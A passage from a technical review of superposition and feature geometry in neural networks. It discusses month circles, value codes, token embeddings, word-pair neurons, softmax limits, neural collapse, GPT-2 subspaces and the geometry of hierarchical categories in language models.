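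The main findings also hold for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Prieto and colleagues used chunks half as long, with no overlap between neighboring samples. The networks again formed clusters by meaning, and the days of the week formed an ordered circle. So the structure isn't specific to Wikipedia or caused by the overlapping windows.

### Exclusivity does not put the months in order

The order of the months around the circle is evidence against exclusivity as its cause. If exactly one of 12 equally common months were active on each input, and nothing else distinguished them, swapping any two months would leave the data unchanged. January would be no closer to February than to August. A network could still place the months on a circle, but every order would work equally well.

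*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from Apollo Research, raised this problem for superposition in general. Language models also arrange weekdays and months in ordered circles, but the usual account of superposition only requires directions to be nearly perpendicular and otherwise leaves their placement arbitrary. One commenter replied that the correlations between all pairs of features already determine the geometry, apart from rotation. The bag-of-words networks support this reply because their circles follow the correlations in the data.

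Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on how often it appears near other words. They count words up to 16 positions apart in Wikipedia and find that how often two months appear together, adjusted for their frequencies, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. They prove that the months' vectors then vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest amplitude and produces the circle, while faster waves bend it into further dimensions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords. The same mathematics gives a regular simplex when siblings are interchangeable.

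Karkada and colleagues replaced all the co-occurrence counts between months with the values expected if the months occurred independently. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order. Seasonal words supply the missing information, because "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

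Even siblings that really are exclusive as current tokens, such as "January" and "February", have similar words around them. A language model could place their directions close together for that reason alone. The embeddings of Karkada and colleagues explain the shape of a sibling set but not how many features fit, because they contain no ReLU and no reconstruction of individual features.

Shared dimensions are weak evidence that siblings benefit from excluding each other. In the bag-of-words networks, siblings share dimensions because they occur together or with the same other words. Shi and colleagues conclude from these results that correlation alone does not determine the arrangement, which also depends on the training objective. A better test of exclusivity would compare siblings that never occur together with siblings that sometimes do and have similar contexts, to see whether the first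 group shares more dimensions.

### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Some circles do not arise from co-occurrence, so Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is the case, such as whether the current token is "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can estimate, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle.

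They trained two networks on tasks that should produce value codes. One adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. The other receives two of the 1,000 largest US cities and outputs the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair of inputs appears only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers or cities are correlated. The addition network nevertheless arranges the numbers in circles, and the city network learns a map. A linear readout trained on some of the cities explains 98% of the variance in the other cities' coordinates.

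The networks also use these values. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the value-coding subspace, removing more than 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% for the cities and from 100% to 94.0% for addition. Removing the value-coding subspace instead reduced accuracy to 22.4% for the cities and 3.1% for addition.

The inputs of these tasks are mutually exclusive siblings, since each input position holds exactly one number or city. A value code depends on this, because the vectors of two numbers on opposite sides of a circle would cancel if both were present. Exclusivity makes the code possible, but the network learns it because of the task. Lack of space is an unlikely cause in the addition network, which has 100 dimensions for its 113 numbers.

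Whether such a code counts as extra capacity depends on whether one counts cities or features. A map places 1,000 mutually exclusive cities in two dimensions, but it stores only two features, the coordinates, which identify a particular city only if they are precise enough. Prieto and colleagues therefore do not treat value-coding structures as superposition. They suggest that one representation may contain both kinds of code, so that a city has a presence feature with its coordinates as one component.

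They propose telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the geometry matches the features' co-occurrence. The results of Karkada and colleagues complicate this test because words outside the sibling set can produce the structure, so the geometry would have to be compared with the co-occurrence of the siblings and all the words they usually appear with. A more direct test is to examine what the network computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) does this for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which represents the months in a circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with a general mechanism for base-10 addition and then converts 14 to February, rather than adding around the circle. A circle of exclusive siblings can therefore look like a value code even when the model doesn't use it as one in the calculation.

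### What a bag of words leaves out

In a bag of words, "January" means only that a passage mentions January somewhere. The data contain no truly exclusive features, such as the identity of the current token, so the experiments cannot show how a network stores such features.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with two layers and 768 dimensions. It also develops clusters and an ordered circle of months. The transformer receives text one token at a time, but training still rewards it for reconstructing a bag of words, because at each position it must output the set of all words that have appeared so far. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, so it can discard earlier words that do not help with the prediction.

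Chunk length connects the two situations. Prieto and colleagues found that longer chunks strengthen the shared structure. Fewer principal components explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder reproduces more of the network's output. Shorter chunks should weaken this structure. With chunks of a single word, all 10,000 features would be mutually exclusive, so no word could help reconstruct another.

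## Observations of language models storing tokens, word pairs and other one-of-many values

Each position in a language model's input holds exactly one token, so the possible tokens are mutually exclusive. The same is true of the possible previous tokens, word pairs ending at that position, and next tokens. Language models represent these values in far fewer dimensions than there are values, but it is much harder to tell how much of this is due to exclusivity, because the values are also rare.

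### The current token

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, represents each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary with an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. That is about 65 tokens per dimension. The developers of today's strongest models don't publish these figures, but OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from 2025, has 201,088 tokens in 2,880 dimensions, or about 70 per dimension.

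Token identity is the clearest natural case of exclusivity because the input format, rather than the way people use words, allows only one token at each position. The features are also binary at the input. Each token has one fixed vector, so "beagle" can't be weakly present.

The bound for random directions guarantees that 50,257 tokens can each have a direction in 768 dimensions with every overlap below 0.24. About 175 dimensions are enough to keep every overlap below 0.5, so a threshold of one half identifies the token. The remaining dimensions are free to encode context.

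Tokens would probably fit in 768 dimensions even if they didn't exclude each other. If 50,257 equally common tokens occurred independently, with an average of one per position, 26% of positions would have two or more. But each token present would typically add only about 1/√768, or 0.04, to the readout of an absent token, so a linear readout would rarely be wrong.

Nor does this kind of storage require training. A newly initialized model has random embeddings, which are already nearly perpendicular.

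### Shared properties in embeddings

Embeddings may also contain another kind of superposition. The vector for "beagle" could be a sum of directions for properties that many words share, such as being a noun or naming an animal. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite vectors as sums of a few learned directions, on GloVe word vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts, and on the embeddings of Pythia, a family of open language models. As a control, they used random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance.

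If words are sums of a few shared properties, the autoencoder should need fewer active directions for them than for the control. The difference was large on made-up data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time, but smaller on GloVe vectors. Passing the vectors through a small network with random weights made both the word vectors and the control look sparser, so apparent sparsity isn't a reliable sign of learned structure.

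This test can't detect the superposition of token identities. A table of random vectors, one per token, would store every identity in superposition, but the test couldn't distinguish it from the control. The autoencoder could in principle learn one direction per word, but Heap and colleagues computed their scores on words left out of training. The small difference for GloVe is therefore evidence about properties that words share, not about exclusive features.

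In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of whole Pythia models, some with random weights. In the random models, the autoencoders' learned directions tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Automatically generated explanations of these directions often scored about as well as those for trained models. When each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector instead of a fixed one, the scores fell nearly to chance. A fixed vector per token is enough to produce single-token features, so finding them in a model is not evidence that training arranged them efficiently.

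### Neurons that respond to word pairs

Word pairs are a harder case because the model has to compute them. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning isn't the sum of their separate meanings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* contains early evidence of how language models represent word pairs. It examines 21 compound words, including "social security", "prime factors" and "credit card", in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each compound, the researchers collected 2,000 short texts that ended in the pair, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. They then trained classifiers to recognize the pair from the activations of a few neurons.

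Many single neurons could do this almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant"). Its strongest responses are misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in a search through 10 billion tokens were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

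Neurons can jointly identify a word pair that none of them identifies alone. For example, three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", but each also responds to other inputs, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

In an idealized version of this code, neurons are either on or off and each word pair switches on three of them. If no two pairs share more than one neuron, the sum over a pair's three neurons is 3 when that pair is present and at most 1 when a different pair is. A layer of the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, enough for about 11 million pairs under this rule. If pairs may share two neurons, all 92 billion triples of neurons are available, but a sum of 3 must then be distinguished from a sum of 2.

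Because the pairs are mutually exclusive, only one contributes to the sum. Otherwise, three other pairs could each activate one of the three neurons for "social security" and together be mistaken for it. This would seldom happen if the pairs were rare, so the code would keep most of its capacity.

Real neurons can't implement every code of this kind. Suppose a neuron adds a contribution from the previous token to one from the current token and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires for "social security" and for "prime factors", those two totals add up to more than twice the threshold. The totals for "social factors" and "prime security" have the same sum, so at least one of these pairs must also make the neuron fire. This does little harm because such combinations hardly ever occur in text.

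The experiment is good evidence of superposition. A neuron's response to unrelated inputs is weak evidence by itself, since Heap and colleagues note that neurons in a random network may also respond this way, but the sum of three neurons is more convincing. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also reports that single neurons predicted the compounds better than random combinations of neurons did, which suggests that neurons are meaningful units here. The experiment is weaker evidence that exclusivity is the reason for superposition, because every one of these pairs is rare as well as exclusive.

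The same models also contain neurons that appear to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model increased its loss on French text by 8%. Languages are nearly exclusive, since a passage is usually in one language, yet some seem to have their own neurons, so exclusivity alone evidently doesn't determine whether features share neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that the features with their own neurons are important enough to justify a whole neuron each, and that they may be less clearly binary than word pairs.

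### Large weights and negative biases

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also checks real neurons for the large weights and negative biases of the circle construction. In all seven models, the product of bias and weight length in the early layers indicates this pattern and is strikingly different from the product in later layers. The paper concludes that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest.

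It also lists reasons for caution. Other factors could produce the same weights, and some forms of superposition might not produce them at all. The construction has one neuron available to read each feature stored in an activation vector, but the claim is about features that share neurons.

A more specific alternative explanation is that recognizing a word pair requires a negative bias even if every pair has its own neuron. The paper's example neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), responds only if both words are present, because either word alone gives a total of zero. Early layers that combine tokens into words would therefore have negative biases with or without superposition. All seven models also come from one family and were trained on the same data, so the pattern could be less general than it looks.

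### Choosing the next token

At the output, the model has to pick one token from the same vocabulary. It gives each token c a score w_c·h + b_c, where h is the last activation vector, w_c is the token's output vector and b_c is a bias. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(w_c·h + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j)

Only differences between scores matter, so the readouts of absent tokens don't have to be zero, as they do in the toy autoencoder. The correct token only has to score higher than the others.

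Some tokens may be unable to score highest for any hidden state h. Without biases, this happens if a token's output vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The vector is then a weighted average of other output vectors, so the token's score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. If the output vectors lie at different points on a circle, each is a corner of the hull, so even in two dimensions, any number of tokens can each score highest for some h.

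Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 models for tokens that can never score highest. For each token, their algorithm looks for a hidden vector h that gives the token the highest score, starting with the token's output vector. If another token scores higher, the algorithm reflects h across the boundary between the two and tries again. If 2,500 attempts fail, a slower exact method determines whether such an h exists.

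None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never come first. The search for a vector that puts each token first took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so a token's own output vector, or something close to it, usually works. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never come first. These were mostly single characters and garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions, and all the translation models had at least 256. The failures therefore result from how training placed rare tokens, not from too few dimensions.

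Letting every class come first takes fewer dimensions than allowing every ranking of the classes. With four classes in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. A language model has to represent more than the top choice, because many contexts have several good continuations. After "They adopted a", the words "dog", "cat" and "child" should all be likely, although only one of them will follow. Because the model must treat several tokens as likely at once, their mutual exclusivity can save only so much capacity at the output. Grivas and colleagues cite earlier work in which too few output dimensions made a language model's predictions worse.

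### Output classes in few dimensions

Image classification is closer to the ideal case, since each picture has one correct label. Researchers have found a pattern they call neural collapse in the last layer of well-trained classifiers. The activation vectors of all images in a class move toward a single point, the points of different classes form a regular simplex, and each class's output vector lines up with its point. A simplex doesn't fit when there are many more classes than dimensions.

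*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an extension for networks in which all these vectors have length 1. It replaces the simplex with a "softmax code", the arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance between any class's vector and the convex hull of the others. This distance is also the most by which an activation vector of length 1 can raise that class's score above the next highest score.

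| Arrangement of 100 classes | Dimensions | Largest possible lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 0.002 |
| antipodal pairs | 50 | 1 |
| regular simplex | 99 | 1.01 |

The simplex again gains almost nothing over antipodal pairs, and in two dimensions the correct class's score barely exceeds that of its closest rival. The networks can compensate for a small lead by dividing all scores by a small number, the temperature. At a typical temperature of 1/30, a lead of 0.002 makes the correct class only 6% more likely than its closest rival. Odds of 100 to 1 would require a temperature of about 0.0004. Dividing by a small temperature has the same effect as making the vectors longer, so it has the same drawback as the large weights in the circle construction.

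To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues trained a 100-class image classifier with a ten-dimensional last layer. At low temperatures, the images of each class collapsed toward a point and the output vectors approached the softmax code. High accuracy on new images also required low temperatures. Training can thus find a nearly optimal arrangement for ten exclusive classes per dimension, at least in a small network with a single set of classes.

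However, the network tends to place "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck", rather than putting similar classes in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues found that forcing a different assignment made the classifier worse. In a toy autoencoder, the features are given as inputs, so mutually exclusive siblings can take opposite directions without hurting performance. But a classifier has to compute the class from the picture, and cats and dogs look alike. This resemblance can explain why siblings have similar directions, as similar contexts can in word embeddings.

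### Finding the subspaces of a language model

Theory predicts that sets which are always active, such as the current and the previous token, should have their own perpendicular subspaces, as the groups did in Huang and Hahn's toy networks. They developed a method to look for such subspaces in real models without specifying in advance what they contain:

1. Rotate all activation vectors in the same way and divide the coordinates into blocks, the candidate subspaces. For GPT-2 small, each block starts with 32 coordinates.
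2. Within each block, find every vector's nearest neighbor in a large sample of other vectors.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller on average.
4. From time to time, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, and merge pairs that share too much.

The motivating example has three mutually exclusive features in a plane and two more on the axis perpendicular to it. One feature from each group is active at a time. Projecting the activation vectors onto the plane puts them all on three lines, so each has a close neighbor. If the vectors are instead projected onto a plane that mixes the two groups, they spread over an area and neighbors are farther apart.

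The method doesn't depend on exclusivity, though. Distances between neighbors are a measure of entropy, or how spread out the vectors are. The dependence between subspaces is

Σ_s H(subspace s) − H(whole space)

where H is the entropy. A rotation doesn't change the second term, so reducing the distances within subspaces makes the subspaces more independent. Huang and Hahn point out that this justifies the method even if a model has no groups of exclusive features.

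For example, suppose a model stores two independent quantities, such as length and brightness, on perpendicular axes, and each varies evenly between 0 and 1. The average distance between neighboring points along an axis is roughly proportional to the width of the range they cover. That width is 1 along each original axis and √2 along axes rotated by 45 degrees. The method would therefore find the original axes, even though length and brightness do not exclude each other and neither axis contains any superposition.

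The merging step also does not distinguish exclusive features from features that usually occur together, because it merges blocks that share information. If a set of exclusive features extends over two blocks, activity in one block predicts inactivity in the other, so the blocks share information. Blocks whose features usually occur together also share information, so the method would merge them too.

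### Tests on GPT-2

Huang and Hahn tested the method on two tasks for which other researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 small computes its answer. In the first, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32. Researchers know which piece of information the activation vector must contain at certain points in each computation.

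For each of five such pieces of information, Huang and Hahn ran the model on a second input in which only that piece differed. They copied one subspace's part of the activation vector from the second run into the first and measured how much the answer changed. If a single subspace holds the information, only that subspace should have an effect. They measured how unequal the subspaces' effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all effects are equal and close to 1 if one subspace has the entire effect. They regard values above 0.6 as good.

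The table averages three versions of the measure: the plain effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance. The best baseline forms subspaces by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder.

| Information | Possible values | Huang and Hahn's method | Best baseline | Random rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| previous token | any token | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
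| position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| the repeated name itself | many names | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| last two digits of the first year | up to 100 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| average | | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The result for the previous token is nearly the highest possible, which is 0.91 with 11 subspaces. One subspace changed the model's answer by 3.60 units, and the next largest change was 0.03. The overall average of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same five tests, with scores from 0.52 to 0.71. The baseline of 0.56 is also the best of several settings.

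If exclusivity produced the subspaces, we might expect the clearest results for large sets of values. The previous token fits this, but the other tests don't show a trend. The position of the repeated name has only two values, first or second, and could fit into one dimension without superposition, yet in layer 6 it is more concentrated than the name itself is in layer 8. Five tests are too few to establish a relationship, but in all of them the model uses each piece of information separately.

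### How much fits into one subspace

Huang and Hahn also inspected the subspaces by looking for inputs that produce similar vectors in them. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, a 64-dimensional subspace encodes the previous token and a 96-dimensional one mostly encodes the exact current token. Two 32-dimensional ones encode the position in the text and the text's topic.

If the 64-dimensional subspace can represent all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, it holds about 785 values per dimension. This is geometrically possible because the bound for random directions guarantees overlaps below 0.83 in 64 dimensions, which would let a decoder identify each token by picking the largest dot product. But Huang and Hahn examined examples and didn't measure how many tokens the subspace can distinguish. In one example, the vector in the subspace appeared to combine the previous two tokens, "copyrighted" and "work".

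The arrangement resembles the theoretical one for always-active sets, but it is less tidy. Five of the 11 subspaces, totalling 512 of the 768 dimensions, encode slightly different mixtures of the most recent tokens, and two have no clear interpretation. The method can only rotate the space and divide it up, so it would return perpendicular subspaces even if GPT-2 stored the current and previous tokens in overlapping ones. Since no subspace can be smaller than 32 dimensions, their sizes don't measure how much room a set of values needs.

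### Larger models

Huang and Hahn repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Nobody has mapped the relevant computations in these models in as much detail, so Huang and Hahn used prompts in which two sources of information conflict. One prompt contains the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed later by a question about the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training.

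Qwen gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. The experimenters then ran a second prompt with the name replaced throughout by an invented one, so that the model had nothing to recall. When they copied a single 256-dimensional subspace from that run, Qwen always gave the answer from the prompt. Copying the same subspace from a run that disrupted only the information in the prompt did not have this effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, mattered for copying from the prompt but not for recall. In Gemma, the method also found subspaces that strongly affected only one of the two sources, while the baseline subspaces mostly affected both.

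These two sources of information aren't mutually exclusive, since every prompt contains both, which is why they conflict. We would expect features that often occur together and need to be read independently to be separated in this way. Exclusivity could matter only within each subspace, where "Physics" and "Literature" are alternative values, but the experiment doesn't examine how those values share dimensions.

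Huang and Hahn's results are therefore good evidence that language models keep some variables in separable subspaces. The results don't show that exclusivity lets a subspace hold more values, because every variable has one value at a time, whether its values have their own overlapping directions or are just different numbers along one axis.

A direct test would give a subspace two values at once. Huang and Hahn don't exchange individual features of a sparse autoencoder because adding "the previous token is Mary" without removing "the previous token is John" produces a vector that encodes both. An experimenter could create many such vectors and check whether the later layers respond to both names, one of them or neither. If they respond to both, the code can represent values that co-occur and doesn't rely on exclusivity. If each name is easy to read alone but the two can't be recovered together,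 the code works only because a position has a single previous token.

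## Observations of language models representing categories and their subtypes

The vectors for hierarchical categories such as "animal", "mammal" and "dog" follow a regular pattern in the output layer of a language model. However, this pattern saves very few dimensions, and much of it also appears for categories made up of random words.

### A vector for "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work with the output vectors γ(y) that a language model uses to score each token y. They look for a vector ℓ that represents "the next word is an animal". Adding ℓ to the final activation vector should make animal words more likely and change nothing else. For example, it must not change the odds of "dog" against "cat", because ℓ would then partly represent dogs or cats.

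Adding ℓ changes the log-odds between two tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). This change must be zero when both tokens are animal words, so all animal words must have the same dot product with ℓ. All other words must also share one dot product with ℓ, which a suitable choice of origin sets to 0. Park and colleagues then scale ℓ so that the dot product for animal words is |ℓ|².

The angles between such vectors depend on the coordinates. Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors:

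g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average output vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. After this transformation, the output vectors vary equally in every direction. The activation vectors undergo the opposite change, so the model's predictions stay the same. Whitening is meant to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes.

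In these coordinates, Park and colleagues prove that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector is perpendicular to the parent's vector. This is because adding the animal vector must not change the odds of mammals against other animals, and the vector that changes those odds is ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. Each child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part specific to the child. The hand-built hierarchy of seven features has the same form, since a dog at full strength was (1, 1, 0, 0), the sum of an animal part and a dog part.

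### Tests with WordNet

The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. A category contains every word below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They estimated a vector for each category with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the category's words have similar values, far from those of other words.

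For any 50 word vectors in 2,048 dimensions, some direction has the same dot product with all of them. A good fit to those words is therefore not evidence that the model represents their category, so Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

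They also added the difference between two parents' vectors to the activation vector and measured the change in log-odds between pairs of words:

| Vector added | Change between the two parents | Change between two subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile: −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food: 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player: −0.2 ± 1.1 |

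The odds between subtypes hardly change on average, but the standard deviation across individual pairs of words is 1.2, so the odds for a given pair typically change by a factor of about three. These vectors were also tested less strictly than the earlier ones, because they came from the full word lists.

The vectors for siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" have clearly positive overlaps, as the theory predicts for vectors that share a parent's component. After shuffling, siblings are nearly perpendicular. The theory also predicts a right angle between a parent's vector and the difference between a child's vector and the parent's. This right angle appears across the noun and verb hierarchies, and also for nouns in Llama-3-8B. It depends on whitening, and in Gemma it disappears if the experimenters only subtract the average vector.

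### How many dimensions a hierarchy saves

Park and colleagues also prove that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can produce every probability distribution over them. Such a distribution has k − 1 independent log-odds. Each is a linear function of the activation vector, so the categories' vectors must differ in k − 1 independent directions.

This simplex doesn't have to be regular, unlike the simplices in toy autoencoders. The result also limits how many dimensions exclusivity can save. If a model can assign any combination of probabilities to ten dog breeds, it needs nine dimensions to tell them apart, even if the breeds are strictly mutually exclusive.

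The parent accounts for the one remaining dimension. If the children cover all of the parent's words, the parent's vector is a weighted average of theirs, so a parent and ten children fit into ten dimensions instead of eleven. A hierarchy saves one dimension for each set of siblings and needs as many dimensions as it has bottom-level categories.

| Children per parent | Levels | Categories | Dimensions | Saving |
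| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 3 | 10,101 | 10,000 | 1% |

If separate sibling sets must be perpendicular, Gemma's 2,048 dimensions have room for 204 parents with ten children each. The 957 categories in the WordNet test would fit even if each had its own dimension, so these categories alone don't require superposition.

Many more simplices fit if they can overlap slightly. For two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space, the largest overlap between a direction in one and a direction in the other is typically about 0.12. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) proposes that language models use such an arrangement. In its version of the superposition hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of many features that can each have several dimensions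 and that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The paper also proves upper and lower bounds on how many such subspaces fit.

The gain then comes from allowing sets to overlap slightly, and allowing single directions to overlap works just as well. The bound for random directions guarantees that about 780 million of them fit in 2,048 dimensions with overlaps below 0.2, and saving one dimension in ten adds almost nothing to that number.

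### Random categories have the same geometry

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears where there is no hierarchy. They applied the original code to five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated things. These categories also formed polytopes and showed the same right angles. Animal categories did too when random vectors replaced the model's output vectors. In another test, words for joy and sadness appeared perpendicular, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

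A vocabulary of six tokens shows how this can happen. Suppose that the tokens' whitened vectors a, b, c, d, e and f are perpendicular and have length 1. We declare the first three tokens to be a category and each of them to be a subtype. The category's vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3, which has a squared length of 1/3. Its dot product with a is also 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the difference between a and itself. It is perpendicular to a − b as well. These are the relations that Park and colleagues found, but the category is arbitrary. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c in their version of this example. The sum is perpendicular to a − b, but its dot product with the child–parent difference is −2.)

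Gemma has 125 tokens per dimension, so its output vectors can't all be perpendicular, but whitening keeps their overlaps small on average. In m dimensions, the average squared length of the whitened vectors is m, and the average of (g(i)·g(j))² over all pairs of tokens is also m. If the vectors have similar lengths, a typical overlap is 1/√m, or 0.022 for Gemma, the same as for random directions.

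Simplices are even easier to obtain. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in a high-dimensional space almost never do. Golechha and colleagues add that in 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is very unlikely to fall inside the polytope formed by other random vectors unless there are more than 2^1,000 of them.

The simplex result is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Park and colleagues presented it as a main theorem in the first version of their paper. In the final version, they moved it to an appendix and described categories more generally as polytopes.

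### Which controls answer the objection

In a reply to the post, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. Park also pointed out that the plot of emotion words didn't use a separately estimated vector for joy. Separately estimated vectors for joy and sadness have a cosine of 0.22. The sadness vector is far from perpendicular to the difference between the joy and sadness vectors, with a cosine of 0.68.

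The first new baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and the child–parent difference is then far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimensionality alone does not explain the right angles. But this result is almost inevitable with a random parent. If two perpendicular vectors have the same length, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the subtracted one. A real parent differs from a random one because it overlaps with its child, and some of that overlap is automatic, since the parent's word list contains the child's.

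In the second baseline, shuffling the output vectors makes every category meaningless but keeps the smaller lists inside the larger ones. The cosines stay close to zero, which confirms that this nesting matters.

To remove the effect of nesting, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real output vectors, but some were around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. We can reproduce values of this size by averaging perpendicular word vectors. The expected cosine is −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.10 for a child with a tenth of them. Leaving out words makes the parent's average noisier and therefore longer, which pushes its dot product with the child-minus-parent difference below zero. Real categories are less sensitive to this noise because their words share a large component.

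This control answers part of the objection. It shows that the words of a real category share a component that random words lack, though the test on held-out words shows this more directly. It is much weaker evidence that training made parent vectors perpendicular to the child–parent differences. Whenever a parent's vector is the weighted average of its children's, its dot products with those differences average to exactly zero, whatever the vectors are.

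The average overlap between siblings is a poor measure of capacity. Subtracting the parent from k equally large siblings leaves specific parts that add up to zero. If these parts have equal lengths, their average overlap must be −1/(k − 1), or −0.11 for ten siblings. Ten siblings have this average whether they form a regular simplex, which uses nine dimensions, or five antipodal pairs, which use only five. To find out how compactly a model stores siblings, one would have to count the dimensions that their specific parts occupy.

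### Incidental and structural sharing

Even if sibling concepts share dimensions, exclusivity may not be the reason. Ivanov and colleagues call sharing incidental when the concepts are independent in meaning and share space only because they rarely occur together. They regard this as a compression trick that researchers would like to undo. They call sharing structural when the arrangement reflects a relation between the concepts, so separating them into independent directions discards information.

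Sibling concepts are both mutually exclusive and related, but the two explanations for their sharing predict different results. If sharing is incidental, any two concepts that never occur together are suitable partners, so siblings should share no more than unrelated concepts that are equally exclusive, and the pairing should look arbitrary. If sharing is structural, siblings should overlap more than unrelated concepts do, in a pattern that matches their relations.

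Engels and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, grouped the learned directions by similarity, and plotted what each group reconstructs. In both models, one group placed the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months.

Exclusivity alone can't explain the calendar order, either here or in the month circles that come from word counts, so the order is strong evidence of structural sharing. But the relation may be as simple as appearing near the same words.

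Engels and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define multi-dimensional features. They exclude any feature that is a sum of independent features or a mixture of features that never occur together. Their example of a mixture is "breed of dog", with each breed at its own corner of a simplex. To measure how close a feature comes to being a mixture, they look for a projection that puts as many of its points as possible near zero. If seven values are at the corners of a simplex, one projection puts six of them (86%) at zero. If they are evenly spaced on a circle, a projection can put at most two (29%) at zero.

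By this definition, exclusive siblings with no other relation are separate features, while the weekdays form a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to answer questions about adding days or months. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition instead, which makes this less certain.

### One circle or seven separate states

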